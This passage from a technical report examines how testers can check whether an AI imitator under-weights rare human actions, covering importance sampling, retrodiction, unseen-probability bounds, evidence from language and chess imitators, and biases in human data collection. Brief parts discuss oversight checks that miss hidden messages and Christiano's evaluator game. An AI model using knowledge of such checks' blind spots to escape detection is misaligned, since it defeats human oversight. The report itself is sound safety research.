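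Yang and colleagues mainly compared how many samples each method needed for 95 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. For GPT-2 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and outputs of 50 tokens, their method needed about 1,100 samples on average, against 92 million for direct sampling. It was still about 950 times more efficient after they counted the computation used to train the proposal. It needed fewer samples than direct sampling in 230 of the 235 single-token cases. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ averaged a factor of about 15.

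Results were weaker for events that can happen in more ways. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the method needed at most 196 times fewer samples, and including training reduced this saving to 11 times. For the other four events of this type, training the proposal took more work than direct sampling would have. The method also needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 for comparable single tokens.

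These are strong results for very rare events, but the evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from the reference probabilities, not the proposal's own statistics. Someone testing an imitator has no such reference unless they collect actions from people.

### Why a batch of draws cannot measure its own gaps

Yang and colleagues explain why the proposal's own draws are a poor guide to its coverage. The variance of an estimate depends on how often the proposal produces the event and on how well it reproduces the proportions of different outputs within the event. They measure the mismatch in proportions by the chi-square divergence, which in this report's notation is

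χ² = Σ q_R(a) · [h_R(a)/q_R(a) − 1]², summed over the actions a in R,

where q_R is the proposal restricted to R. As the number of draws grows, the effective sample size divided by the number of draws in R approaches 1/(1 + χ²).

One toy experiment used a proposal that concentrated on one side of an event and neglected the other, and estimated χ² from small batches of its draws. Most batches contained nothing from the neglected side, so the estimates were far below the true value. The estimate is least reliable when coverage is worst, because the outputs that contribute most to χ² are the ones the proposal rarely produces.

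In the worked example, the true χ² is about 150. A run that misses B has an effective sample size of 200 from 250 draws in R. That ratio of 0.8 implies a χ² of only 0.25. The training program of Yang and colleagues has a target ratio of 0.1 once the event is common enough. Because 0.8 is above that target, the program would respond to a batch like this one by weakening the penalty, which would let the proposal concentrate further.

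Batches in the toy experiment gave much better estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the proposal to the target, which is one reason to use it as the penalty. But like the divergence from m to h, it is barely affected by B, which contributes only −0.01 to a value of about 1.5 within R.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the penalty cannot recover parts of an event that the surrogate systematically overlooks. They therefore want the surrogate to score every route to the event highly, even if it also gives high scores to some outputs outside the event. False positives only waste samples, whereas the proposal gives too little probability to an overlooked route. In a preliminary test, they used a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" for events that also allowed other tokens. Estimation error increased as the event grew beyond what the surrogate targeted.

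For an imitator, a penalty of this kind may even make the problem worse. B scores highly enough on the utility function, but the imitator's distribution, m, gives it almost no probability, and penalising departures from m keeps the proposal close to m. Yang and colleagues penalise departures from p, which makes sense because p is also their target.

Other common checks can fail too. Yang and colleagues tried a method by Dorman and colleagues that explores a model's outputs by repeatedly cutting one at a random point and generating a new ending. With 128,000 outputs per event, it gave reasonable estimates for two tokens with probabilities above one in 100,000, but found no examples of three rarer ones. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, a standard check on such methods, tests whether several independent searches have settled into the same distribution. Yang and colleagues warn that searches may pass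 this check even when all of them have missed the event, since their results can still match one another.

Even a known reference value does not help if the tester chooses the wrong measure of error. Relative squared error is at most 1 for an underestimate but 81 for a tenfold overestimate. By this measure, Yang and colleagues found their largest improvement over direct sampling on the token they had estimated worst, because their estimates for it were far too low.

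### Samplers that return zero

Some searches miss the event completely. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a widely used version of this problem. They fed random inputs to a language model and asked how often it gave a particular token the highest probability of coming next. They used models of one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, and tested tokens for which this happens with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind through each model. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

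Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods were importance samplers. Both tilted the input distribution by the exponential of a score, much as a tester would tilt an imitator toward high utility. These two methods were the most accurate overall, but Wu and Hilton cautioned that an importance sampler has to find inputs that trigger the output and will probably give no positive estimate when those inputs are hard to find.

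Their extreme case is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code designed to be infeasible to reverse, so nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash. But the hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. They were therefore also interested in methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) without finding an input that produces the output.

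The loss that Wu and Hilton used to score estimates is undefined at zero, so they fitted a curve from each method's estimates to the reference probabilities, which raised the zeros to small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that this adjustment requires probabilities that a tester would not have in real use. They proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and applied it to the same benchmark. The two importance samplers often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero.

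Parulekar and Liu tried a different sampler, which works with internal activations and approaches the rare region in stages. When they penalised over- and underestimates about equally, its estimates were usually closer to the reference values than those of the best earlier method. An earlier extrapolation method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates more. Some of their sampler's estimates were still far too low. They traced this to the distribution they had assumed for the activations and not to poor exploration of it, so the sampler could work properly and still give the wrong answer.

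An estimate of zero is easier to notice than one of 0.0040, but it is no more informative about what the search missed. The standard error calculated from a run of zeros is also zero.

### Scoring human actions under the imitator

A more useful check works in the opposite direction, by recording what people do and calculating the probability the imitator assigned to each action. The score for each action is the logarithm of that probability. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on Arbital, a website mainly about mathematics and AI alignment, calls this check "retrodiction" because the imitator must be able to show in hindsight that the person's answer was likely.

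This check can find B when applied to fresh human actions, as B is absent from 500 human choices in only 8 per cent of runs. The imitator must not have trained on these actions, since it could have memorised any that it trained on.

Arbital contrasts retrodiction with adversarial training, in which a second model tries to distinguish the imitator's answers from a person's. Adversarial training can catch an imitator that fails at Sudoku, because the second model can check whether a grid is correct. But it can miss differences that are hard to detect, such as a secret message hidden in a picture. Retrodiction doesn't have this problem, because it scores the imitator only on answers that people gave.

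It has two drawbacks, according to the article. One is computational, because a model that can efficiently imitate a person may not be able to efficiently assign a high probability to what the person did. For example, a program can multiply two large random primes as easily as a person with a calculator can, but finding the probability of a given product might require factoring it, which is much harder. Language models avoid part of this difficulty because they give a probability for any exact text. But a tester who wants the probability of a whole plan, however worded, still has to add up the probabilities of a huge number of texts.

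Importance sampling can help with that sum, and the article suggests it may provide a general theory of retrodiction. Here the target is the imitator's own distribution, so the weights are known. If the sampling misses some wordings, the estimate will usually be too low, which makes the imitator look worse than it is. The tester then investigates a plan that may be fine, which is safer than overlooking B.

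The score's other drawback is that it does not show whether a model is bad in absolute terms. An imitator that cannot solve Sudoku may give each correct grid a tiny probability, but a good model of an unpredictable person would also give each of that person's choices a tiny probability. In the worked example, the average of −log m over human actions is 0.085. A perfect imitator would score 0.058, but the tester does not know this number. Even if they did, they could not reliably detect the gap of 0.027, because the average over 500 human actions has a standard error of 0.039.

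The tester therefore has to check the average and also look for groups, such as B, that people choose more often than the imitator predicts. Ideally, the tester defines the groups to check before seeing the data.

### Putting a limit on what remains unseen

Human samples can also limit how much the test might have missed, even when they turn up nothing new. Suppose the tester lists every kind of action that appeared in the tilted test, then collects n fresh human actions. If every one is of a kind already on the list, then with 95 per cent confidence the total probability of a human taking an unlisted kind of action is below about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from setting (1 − d)^n equal to 0.05, where d is that total probability. The same formula gave the number of human actions a tester would need to watch. The bound requires that the tester fix the list before collecting the human actions,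 and that the people act independently in the same situation.

With 500 human actions, the limit is 0.006. B's probability is 0.005, so finding nothing new among those actions does not rule out a missing group as large as B. To show that the missing probability is less than a tenth of h(R), the tester needs about 3,300 human actions with nothing new among them. One new kind of action raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. These limits hold however bad the imitator is, because they depend only on what people did.

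Making the list longer by drawing more actions from the imitator is easy, but it can hide the imitator's errors. A million untilted draws would include B about ten times, so B would be on the list and no longer count as missed, although the imitator still under-weights it 500-fold. A better rule is to count human actions from groups to which the imitator gives less than some chosen probability.

Good–Turing estimation estimates unseen probability in another way. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. If n₁ kinds appear exactly once in a sample of n, the estimated total probability of the unseen kinds is n₁/n. This works because a kind with probability p appears exactly once with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and adding over all kinds gives Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), the expected unseen probability after n − 1 draws. If 12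 kinds of action appear once each among 500 human actions, an estimated 2.4 per cent of what people do is still unseen.

The estimate applies to the distribution that supplied the sample, so draws from the tilted imitator estimate the unseen probability under q, but the tester needs it under h. If B is missing from a run, then A, E and ordinary actions each appear many times, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. The true unseen probability is 0.001 under q and 0.005 under h.

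Adding importance weights makes the estimate correct on average. The tester sums h(a)/q(a) over the kinds seen exactly once and divides by n. The expected value is Σ h(a)(1 − q(a))^(n−1), which is the expected human probability of the kinds that n − 1 draws from the proposal miss, or about 0.003 in the example. But the estimate is zero in the 61 per cent of runs that miss B, and 0.010 in the 30 per cent that draw B exactly once and so have missed nothing.

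With human samples, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as one kind of action. Five hundred written plans will probably all differ in wording, so if each text counts as its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimated unseen probability is 100 per cent. If the categories are too broad, a B plan may be grouped with ordinary ones, and the estimate will be close to zero.

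## Do real imitators under-weight things that people do?

Language models and chess programs trained to imitate people give too little probability to some human behaviour, including rare sentences, minority opinions and mistakes. It is much less clear whether a real imitator would under-weight a rare, useful plan by a factor of 500, as in group B. None of the studies described here directly compares human and model probabilities for such plans.

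### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probabilities of human sentences, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used an artificial language instead. They trained GPT2-medium, a small language model by current standards, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to be learned, so they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

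For each test sentence, they calculated log m − log h, with the artificial language as h. A negative value means the new model under-weights the sentence. The models under-weighted most of the test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer sentences.

Part of this result was certain in advance. The average of log m − log h over sentences from the language is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from h to m. This average is negative for any imperfect model, so such a model under-weights its target's sentences on average. The experiment was needed to show that the error is worse for rare sentences and that more data does not remove it. When LeBrun and colleagues trained models on 30 million sentences, the error shrank at first and then levelled off.

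They show the errors in graphs, but their perplexity figures give a rough idea of the size. A model's perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the next token in the text, so lower is better. GPT2-medium had a perplexity of 25.4 after training on a million sentences and 21.6 after 30 million. No model can have a lower perplexity on average than the true probabilities, so the model trained on a million sentences gave tokens at least 15 per cent too little probability on average. Over a sentence of 20 tokens, that compounds to a factor of about 26. This calculation is approximate because the perplexities are averages over sentences of different lengths. The errors in longer sentences were larger than this compounding would predict.

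The model had shifted probability from rare sentences to strings that the language almost never produces, rather than to common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced random tokens in the test sentences, up to 30 times each, to make 15 million strings. The model over-weighted the heavily altered ones, most of which were nonsense, much as the imitator in the worked example under-weights B and over-weights E.

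This does not show that a model would under-weight a whole plan. A plan can be worded in many ways, and even a sentence with one misplaced word usually still describes the same plan. A model could under-weight some wordings and over-weight others while giving the plan the right total probability. On the other hand, the task was easier than learning real language, because the target was a neural network of the same type as most of the models.

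No one seems to have repeated the experiment with much larger models. In the original study, GPT2-medium did only slightly better than GPT2-small, and models pretrained on ordinary text showed the same pattern.

### Language models as survey participants

Work on larger models has mostly used multiple-choice questions, where researchers can estimate h by counting people's answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 a person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's answers to new ones. They did this for 1,784 people in 19 studies. The model's answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On questions with a correct answer, the model tended to get them all right where people made mistakes.

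*Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) describes a similar pattern for trust in the health care system. The simulated answers clustered near the centre of the scale, and on two questions they showed about 1.4 standard deviations less distrust than people's answers.

Simulated people's answers could vary too little because the people are too alike, or because each one has too few possible answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the second possibility by asking the same simulated person the same question 50 times. They described each person to GPT-4o by six characteristics, including age, income and party. Real people who share those characteristics often disagree, but the model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of the 100 combinations of person and question.

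Fifty repetitions cannot show how improbable the missing answers are. To measure that, Jang and colleagues looked at the model's internal probabilities on artificial tasks, such as choosing one option 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. GPT-4o chose the 70 per cent option in all 200 runs of that task. On some tasks, the log-probability of the first choice exceeded that of the second by more than 14, which puts the second choice's probability below one in a million. If its correct share were 30 per cent, the model would be under-weighting it more than 300,000-fold. The targets were instructions, not records of what people do, but the results show that a widely used model can have errors far larger than the one assumed for B.

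The same model described distributions more accurately than it sampled from them. Jang and colleagues compared its answers on 100 opinion questions with real survey results. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The distance was 0.46 when they pooled the answers of simulated people and 0.22 when they asked the model for the percentages directly.

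*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found an even closer match when it tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of Americans. It used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The models scored 0.056 to 0.090 when they had to choose a single answer, and 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave a probability for each option. This is the best evidence among these studies that language models can reproduce the spread of human answers.

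A model can match a whole population and still leave out minority answers within each group. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real respondents, but up to 67 per cent in the models' answers. A quantilizer needs the distribution for the chosen people in a particular situation, so a good match for the whole population isn't enough. Asking a model for percentages also requires a list of options, and nobody can list every plan a person might write.

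The broadest comparison, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models on 20 datasets of opinions, economic choices and moral dilemmas. A model scores 100 if it matches human answers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than treating all options as equally likely. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Larger models generally did better, and newer ones may well do better still.

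Like the average training loss, all these scores mainly reflect common answers. In the worked example, the total variation distance between people and the imitator is 0.005, which would be an almost perfect match in any of these studies.

### Human moves in chess

Online chess provides much larger records of what people do, along with engines that can evaluate each move. Researchers usually score chess imitators by how often the model's most likely move is the one the person played. Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matched 57.1 per cent of human moves in 884,049 positions. This score doesn't measure how well a model predicts rare moves, because a model could get the same result while giving every move except its first choice a probability of almost zero.

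Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, come closer to checking the probabilities themselves. They trained two versions of a chess imitator, one with the players' clock times as an input and one without, and sampled moves from both. When players had less than 5 per cent of their time left, they blundered in 11.6 per cent of positions. The version with clock times blundered in 11.4 per cent. The version without them blundered in 9.5 per cent, so it under-weighted blunders by a factor of only 1.2.

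These averages cover many positions, so they could hide large errors about particular moves. They still show that an imitator with the right information can reproduce the overall frequency of a fairly uncommon kind of behaviour. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first version false readings that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0 per cent.

The version without clock times played too weakly when players had plenty of time and too strongly when they were short of it. It had learned a single average for situations it could not tell apart. Such averaging can produce an error as large as the one for B. Suppose people take an action with probability 0.005 in one situation and never in 499 others that look identical to the imitator. If all 500 are equally common, the imitator does best by giving the action its average probability, 0.00001, in each. That average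 is correct, but it under-weights the action 500-fold in the one situation where people take it.

Averaging over different people has a similar effect. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) compares Maia-2, an earlier model in the same series, with individual players. For the former world champion Alexander Alekhine, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.051 between two sets of his own games and 0.175 between his games and Maia-2's play. Training on his games reduced the latter to 0.129, and adding a search over future moves reduced it to 0.100. A model trained to imitate a few trusted people may therefore still behave too much like the average person.

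Chess imitators also do well on some uncommon types of move. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a model called Allie matched 55.7 per cent of all human moves but 70 per cent of en passant captures and 87 per cent of pawn promotions. These moves are rare mainly because players seldom get the chance to make them. When a pawn can promote, promoting it is usually the obvious choice. The result does not show how well Allie predicts moves that are available but rarely chosen.

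The behaviour missing from the survey and chess imitators is mostly minority answers and mistakes, not unusually good ideas. A model that knows more than the people it imitates may over-weight useful actions, which is the error in group E. A model that is worse than people at a task would tend to under-weight them, as with the imitator that cannot solve Sudoku. A tester should therefore look for groups like B mainly in tasks where people are still better than the imitator.

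### Limited data and the training loss

An imitator can under-weight an action because it has seen too few examples of it. Training data rarely repeat a situation the hundreds of times needed to include an action like B, so the imitator has to generalise from other situations. In LeBrun and colleagues' experiment, the error on training sentences fell almost to zero after about five passes through the data, but the error on new sentences remained. Even very large datasets omit many phrases. In web text, a sequence of three or more tokens still had a substantial chance of being new after 10 million earlier ones.

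The standard training loss discourages complete omissions, because it becomes infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to something people do in the training data. It penalises the opposite error less, since spreading 1 per cent of the imitator's probability over nonsense adds only about 0.01 to the loss. This fits the finding of LeBrun and colleagues that models spread probability too evenly across possible sentences.

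But correcting an error about a rare action lowers the loss very little. If one in a thousand training examples resembles the situation in the worked example, fixing the error about B would lower the overall loss by only 0.00003. A model with limited capacity can lower its loss more by improving its predictions of common actions.

### Post-training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. This post-training can greatly narrow its outputs. Jang and colleagues compared three models before and after instruction tuning by asking them to sample from five stated distributions. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target distribution.

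| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

They also followed OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every stage of training. The distance was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on human preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training does not always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code, but no instruction tuning, had a distance of only 0.17.

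Reinforcement learning favours narrow outputs because it rewards a model for producing good answers, not for covering everything that people say. Hu and colleagues contrast this with the original training loss, which penalises a model for missing human answers. This difference in training objective can't fully explain the narrowing, because Mistral narrowed too, and its developers describe its post-training as supervised learning without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

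In 13 pairs of original and tuned models, Hu and colleagues found that post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the tuned models did worse than the originals. The correlation between human disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94. However, the researchers read the original models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state percentages. The tuned models might have done worse if the researchers had sampled their answers.

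*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) gives some contrary evidence. Entropy calibration compares how random a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text. Instruction tuning improved calibration for most of the model families tested, but not for Llama 3, possibly because the text was divided into tokens incorrectly. Both findings could be true. If the original model's text is too random overall, narrowing its outputs can bring the randomness closer to the human level while also removing unusual answers that people give.

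An imitator for a quantilizer would therefore probably be safer without ordinary post-training, though it might then follow task descriptions less well. Hu and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model trained further on data from psychology experiments. On questions that divide people, it did better than models with ordinary instruction tuning, but it scored 8.5 overall, against 16.6 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

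### Temperature and truncation

Even a perfectly trained imitator can under-weight actions if the developer changes how it is sampled. Developers often sample at a temperature, T, by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 favour the likelier options. Suppose an imitator correctly gives two options probabilities of 0.995 and 0.005. At a temperature of 0.7, the setting that Peng and colleagues normally used, the second option's probability falls to about 0.0005, a tenth of its correct value. At 0.5, it falls to about 0.000025, which is 1/200 of its correct value.

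Developers may lower the temperature because doing so can improve results on common measures of success. Peng and colleagues got their best overall results at a temperature of zero, where the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that its chess models played better when their probabilities were more concentrated, because they wasted fewer moves on unlikely options. The strongest model was rated about 670 points above the weakest, enough to win almost every game between them.

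Truncation goes further by removing unlikely options. *Amadeus* (2026), a study of simulated games between imitators of different players, samples each move from the model's five most likely candidates and favours the stronger ones, so every other move has zero probability. Kumar S (2026) reports in *Otter* that for Otter, a chess imitator trained on 117 million games, the human move was among the model's top five in 91 per cent of positions. Sampling Otter in the same way would rule out the other 9 per cent of human moves.

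The losses can be greater for text, because one excluded word makes the whole text impossible to sample. If each word a person writes has an independent 1 per cent chance of being excluded, about 63 per cent of 100-word plans will contain at least one excluded word. A truncated proposal can therefore break the support condition.

Unlike the other causes, this one is easy to avoid, because the tester can sample from the full distribution at a temperature of 1. The tester can also calculate which human actions truncation would exclude. But if the finished quantilizer will use truncation, the tester needs to compare people with the truncated imitator, since the agent will use that distribution.

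### Measuring rare, useful actions

The survey studies are too small to show what happens to very rare answers. Jang and colleagues used 100 simulated people per question. An answer with a true probability of 0.005 would be absent from 100 independent draws 61 per cent of the time, even with a perfect imitator. Most survey questions also have only a few options, so there are few rare answers to study.

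Chess has enough data, but most positions after the opening occur only once, so researchers cannot count how often people choose each move in a given position. They can instead pool many positions. If an imitator is well calibrated, people should play the moves it gives a probability of 0.001 about once in every thousand opportunities.

A researcher could look for a group like B by selecting positions where a chess engine rates one move as clearly best and the imitator gives that move a probability below 0.001. Dziwniel and Lu's test set contains 1,485,359 positions with a human move. If one in a hundred met these conditions, there would be nearly 15,000. If the imitator were calibrated, people would have found the best move fewer than 15 times, but if people find such moves with probability 0.005, they would have found them about 74 times. The researcher would have to select the positions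 without looking at the human moves, because choosing only positions where people found the best move would make almost any imitator seem to under-weight it.

The closest existing work, *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), studies good moves that people tend to overlook. It compares the original Maia with Leela, a much stronger engine, and finds that Maia shares several human biases, such as a preference for captures and checks. It does not compare Maia's probabilities with how often people find the overlooked moves, so Maia could share these biases and still give those moves far too little probability.

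Even for chess, the proposed count would not settle whether the imitator under-weights things that people do, because within the selected positions the imitator might under-weight some moves 500-fold and over-weight others enough to hide this. A chess player also has only about 30 legal moves to choose from, while someone writing a plan has vastly more options and no engine to identify the best ones.

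## How does the proposal shape the human data that is collected?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people can report the human probability of an action, h(a). Nobody can, so a tester has to collect other data. People can carry out the task themselves, rate an action, choose from a menu, or supply examples for a classifier, a program that learns to tell human actions from the imitator's. Each method estimates something different, and the proposal can distort the results of all of them except carrying out the task.

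### Four ways to ask

The simplest method is free demonstration, which means recording what people do without showing them any candidate actions. This estimates h(a) directly. The proposal doesn't influence the answers, but it doesn't save any human time either.

To collect ratings, the tester shows people an action from the proposal and asks how likely they would be to take it. Their answers measure how the action looks once someone else has thought of it. But people can only take actions that occur to them, so

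h(a) = P(a comes to mind) · P(the person chooses a, given that it comes to mind).

Suppose the actions in E occur to one person in 50,000, and half of those people choose one of them. Then h(E) is 0.00001, as in the example. People who see such an action might honestly say there is an even chance they would take it. A tester who used that answer as h(E) would overestimate it 50,000-fold. The imitator gives E a probability of 0.001, so the tester would conclude that it under-weights E, when it actually over-weights E a hundredfold.

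Ratings are better than demonstrations at finding actions that people would reject. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that make mistakes in the real world because the simulator they trained in left something out, such as a driving agent that has never encountered an ambulance. It compares demonstrations of the task, judgements of whether the agent's own action was acceptable, and corrections given while the agent acted. In two simple games, with a program simulating the person, corrections were informative because they applied directly to what the agent did. Demonstrations sometimes failed to cover important errors the agent might make.

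Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point out that an agent may act acceptably even when it acts differently from the demonstrator. For the same reason, acceptable actions are weak evidence of good imitation. People could approve of everything an imitator proposes even if it almost never proposes B.

Menu choices estimate the probability that people pick an action when they see the other options on the menu, and this probability can change with the menu.

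A classifier comes closest to estimating the importance weight itself. If the tester trains it on equal numbers of human and imitator actions, the best possible classifier gives an action this probability of being human:

D(a) = h(a)/[h(a) + m(a)].

Dividing D by 1 − D gives h(a)/m(a), the importance weight for draws from the untilted imitator, so nobody has to report h(a). D is 0.5 for A, 0.998 for B and about 0.01 for E. However, people and the imitator agree so closely about ordinary actions that even this classifier would be right only 50.25 per cent of the time, which a tester could easily mistake for guessing. The classifier would also have to learn about B from two or three examples in 500 human actions. If people had picked those 500 actions from the imitator's suggestions instead of acting freely, there would probably be no examples of B.

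| What people do | What the answers estimate | Group B | Group E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act freely | h(a) | Appears in about one answer in 200 | Almost never appears |
| Rate a shown action | How good the action looks once someone suggests it | Gets no ratings unless the proposal draws it | May look far more human than it is |
| Choose from a menu | Probability of choosing a from that menu | Gets no votes unless the proposal draws it | May gain votes from people who would not have thought of it |
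| Supply examples for a classifier | h(a)/m(a) | Looks human if people act freely | Looks like the imitator's work once enough examples appear |

### What comes to mind and what looks good

Psychologists have measured how much a menu changes people's choices. *Retrieval-constrained valuation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) asked 2,811 people for their favourites in six categories, including fruit, fish for dinner and fast food chains. Some people saw a menu and others came up with options themselves. Another 256 people listed as many items as they could in a limited time. The options that people chose more often without a menu, such as McDonald's, apples and salmon, were generally the ones that came to mind most easily in the listing task.

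Zhang and colleagues then predicted the choices people made without a menu:

P(choose i) is proportional to Σ P(M comes to mind) · P(choose i from M), summed over possible sets of options M.

They estimated the first factor from the lists and the second from the menu choices. On average, the predictions explained 94 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each option (R² = 0.94). Neither factor alone predicted the choices well.

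A tester could try to recover h in the same way, by combining menu choices with a listing task. But this method also depends on free human answers, because B would have to appear in lists that people produce without prompting. It may not work for complicated plans, since Zhang and colleagues studied familiar products that people can recall by name. *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015) described the evidence on how people generate options as scattered and inconclusive, with some theories emphasising memory and others search and reasoning.

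Ratings may be especially misleading in unusual situations. Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that options come to mind because they have generally worked well in the past, and that people then choose among them by how well they suit the present. In one experiment, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and could not eat anything moist, chewy or with seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, then listed every dish they had considered.

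The 185 people analysed generally liked 66 per cent of the dishes that came to mind (rating them above the midpoint of a seven-point scale) and generally disliked 13 per cent. But only 49 per cent of the dishes were good choices after dental surgery, and 33 per cent were poor ones. People had to recall the dishes afterwards, so the lists may be incomplete. The situation was also designed to make people's usual preferences unhelpful. Even so, the results suggest that an action can suit an unusual situation very well and still occur to few people. If a tester shows people the action, they will rate it highly, and the rating will overstate h(a).

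### A menu without B

Within R, free human choices are 44 per cent A, 55 per cent B and 0.1 per cent E. Suppose the tester draws a menu from the imitator that contains A and E but not B. If the people who would have chosen B split between A and E in the usual proportions, A gets 0.004/0.00401, or 99.8 per cent, of the choices. The imitator, restricted to the same menu, gives A 80 per cent and E 20 per cent. The tester correctly learns that the imitator makes E too likely, but wrongly concludes that people nearly always choose A when they do something rare and useful.

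Including B on a few menus barely changes the overall totals. Suppose each menu has ten draws from the most strongly tilted imitator, which puts all its probability in R. Only 2 per cent of menus include B. If B gets 55 per cent of the choices on those menus, it gets 1.1 per cent of all choices, a fiftieth of its true share. The tester can avoid this by comparing A and B only on menus that include both, but 50 menus would provide about one such comparison.

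Adding a "none of these" option would do little to reveal that B is missing from the menu. Even if everyone who wanted B chose "none of these", so would the 99.1 per cent of people who would have done something ordinary. Leaving B off the menu therefore raises the share of "none" answers only from 99.1 to 99.6 per cent.

The tester could ask people who answer "none" what they would do instead. This would reveal B, but it would turn the menu back into a free demonstration, and only one person in 200 would name B. Adding every ordinary action to the menu would make "none" a clearer signal, but on average only 2.5 people in 500 would choose it because of B.

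Some of those people may not choose "none". Zhang and colleagues note that people whose favourite is missing from a menu may settle for another item. If half the people who wanted B settled for A, the number of useful "none" answers would halve. Others might see A, decide it is good enough and never think of B.

### Answering without seeing the imitator's action

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a procedure that doesn't show people the machine's choice. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a human overseer and an AI imitator each perform the same task, and a second AI system, the evaluator, tries to tell which output came from which. The imitator tries to make its output look human. Unusually, the overseer also tries to fool the evaluator, by making their own work look like the imitator's.

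Once the system is in use, the imitator picks an action for each decision, and the system usually carries it out. Occasionally, at random or when another system flags a possible error, the system pauses before acting. The overseer studies the situation without seeing the proposed action, and may question the evaluator about how it will judge. The overseer then chooses an action that achieves what they want and is likely to pass as the imitator's. The evaluator sees both actions and guesses which is which. If it guesses correctly, it gains a point and the imitator loses one. If it guesses wrong, it loses a point and the imitator gains one.

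This avoids the menu problem, because the overseer can think of B even if the imitator would never propose it. But the instruction to act like the imitator introduces another bias. Since people take B 500 times as often as the imitator does, a good evaluator will learn that B is strong evidence of a human, and an overseer who wants to fool the evaluator should therefore avoid B. The data will then come from a changed human distribution, in which people avoid doing things the imitator doesn't do.

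Christiano accepts this drawback because some human behaviour may be beyond the imitator's abilities. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player cannot learn to do. The evaluator may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to look human could then waste time chasing stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. If the human stops collecting stars, the AI can learn a strategy that both can carry out.

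Whether this is a good trade-off for B depends on why the imitator gives B too little probability. If the imitator can't carry out B, copying people who avoid B may be better than copying B badly. But if it has only seen too few examples, the overseer should keep demonstrating B. The evaluator would then reward the imitator for producing B more often, because it can recognise B as human. The overseer and the imitator can become indistinguishable to the evaluator either by both using B or by both avoiding it, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that they will both use it.

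Christiano also suspects a similar effect in ordinary imitation learning, where researchers tend to choose tasks that current systems can do and demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy. A tester who relies on such demonstrations may therefore underestimate how often people would otherwise take B.

### Retraining the imitator on the answers

A developer will probably use the answers to improve the imitator as well as to test it. To see what happens to B, suppose again that people report h(a) exactly. In each round, the tester sends half of the proposal's draws to R and asks people about 500 actions. The developer then sets the imitator's probability for each checked action to the human probability and rescales the rest.

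The first round almost certainly corrects E, and A needs no correction. If B does not appear, its probability hardly changes, and the second round finds no errors unless it draws B. The imitator and the test now both give a probability of about 0.0040 for R, but the true value is 0.0090.

Correcting E helps a little because some of the draws that would have gone to E now go to other actions in R. The table shows how often B remains unseen for three starting values of m(B).

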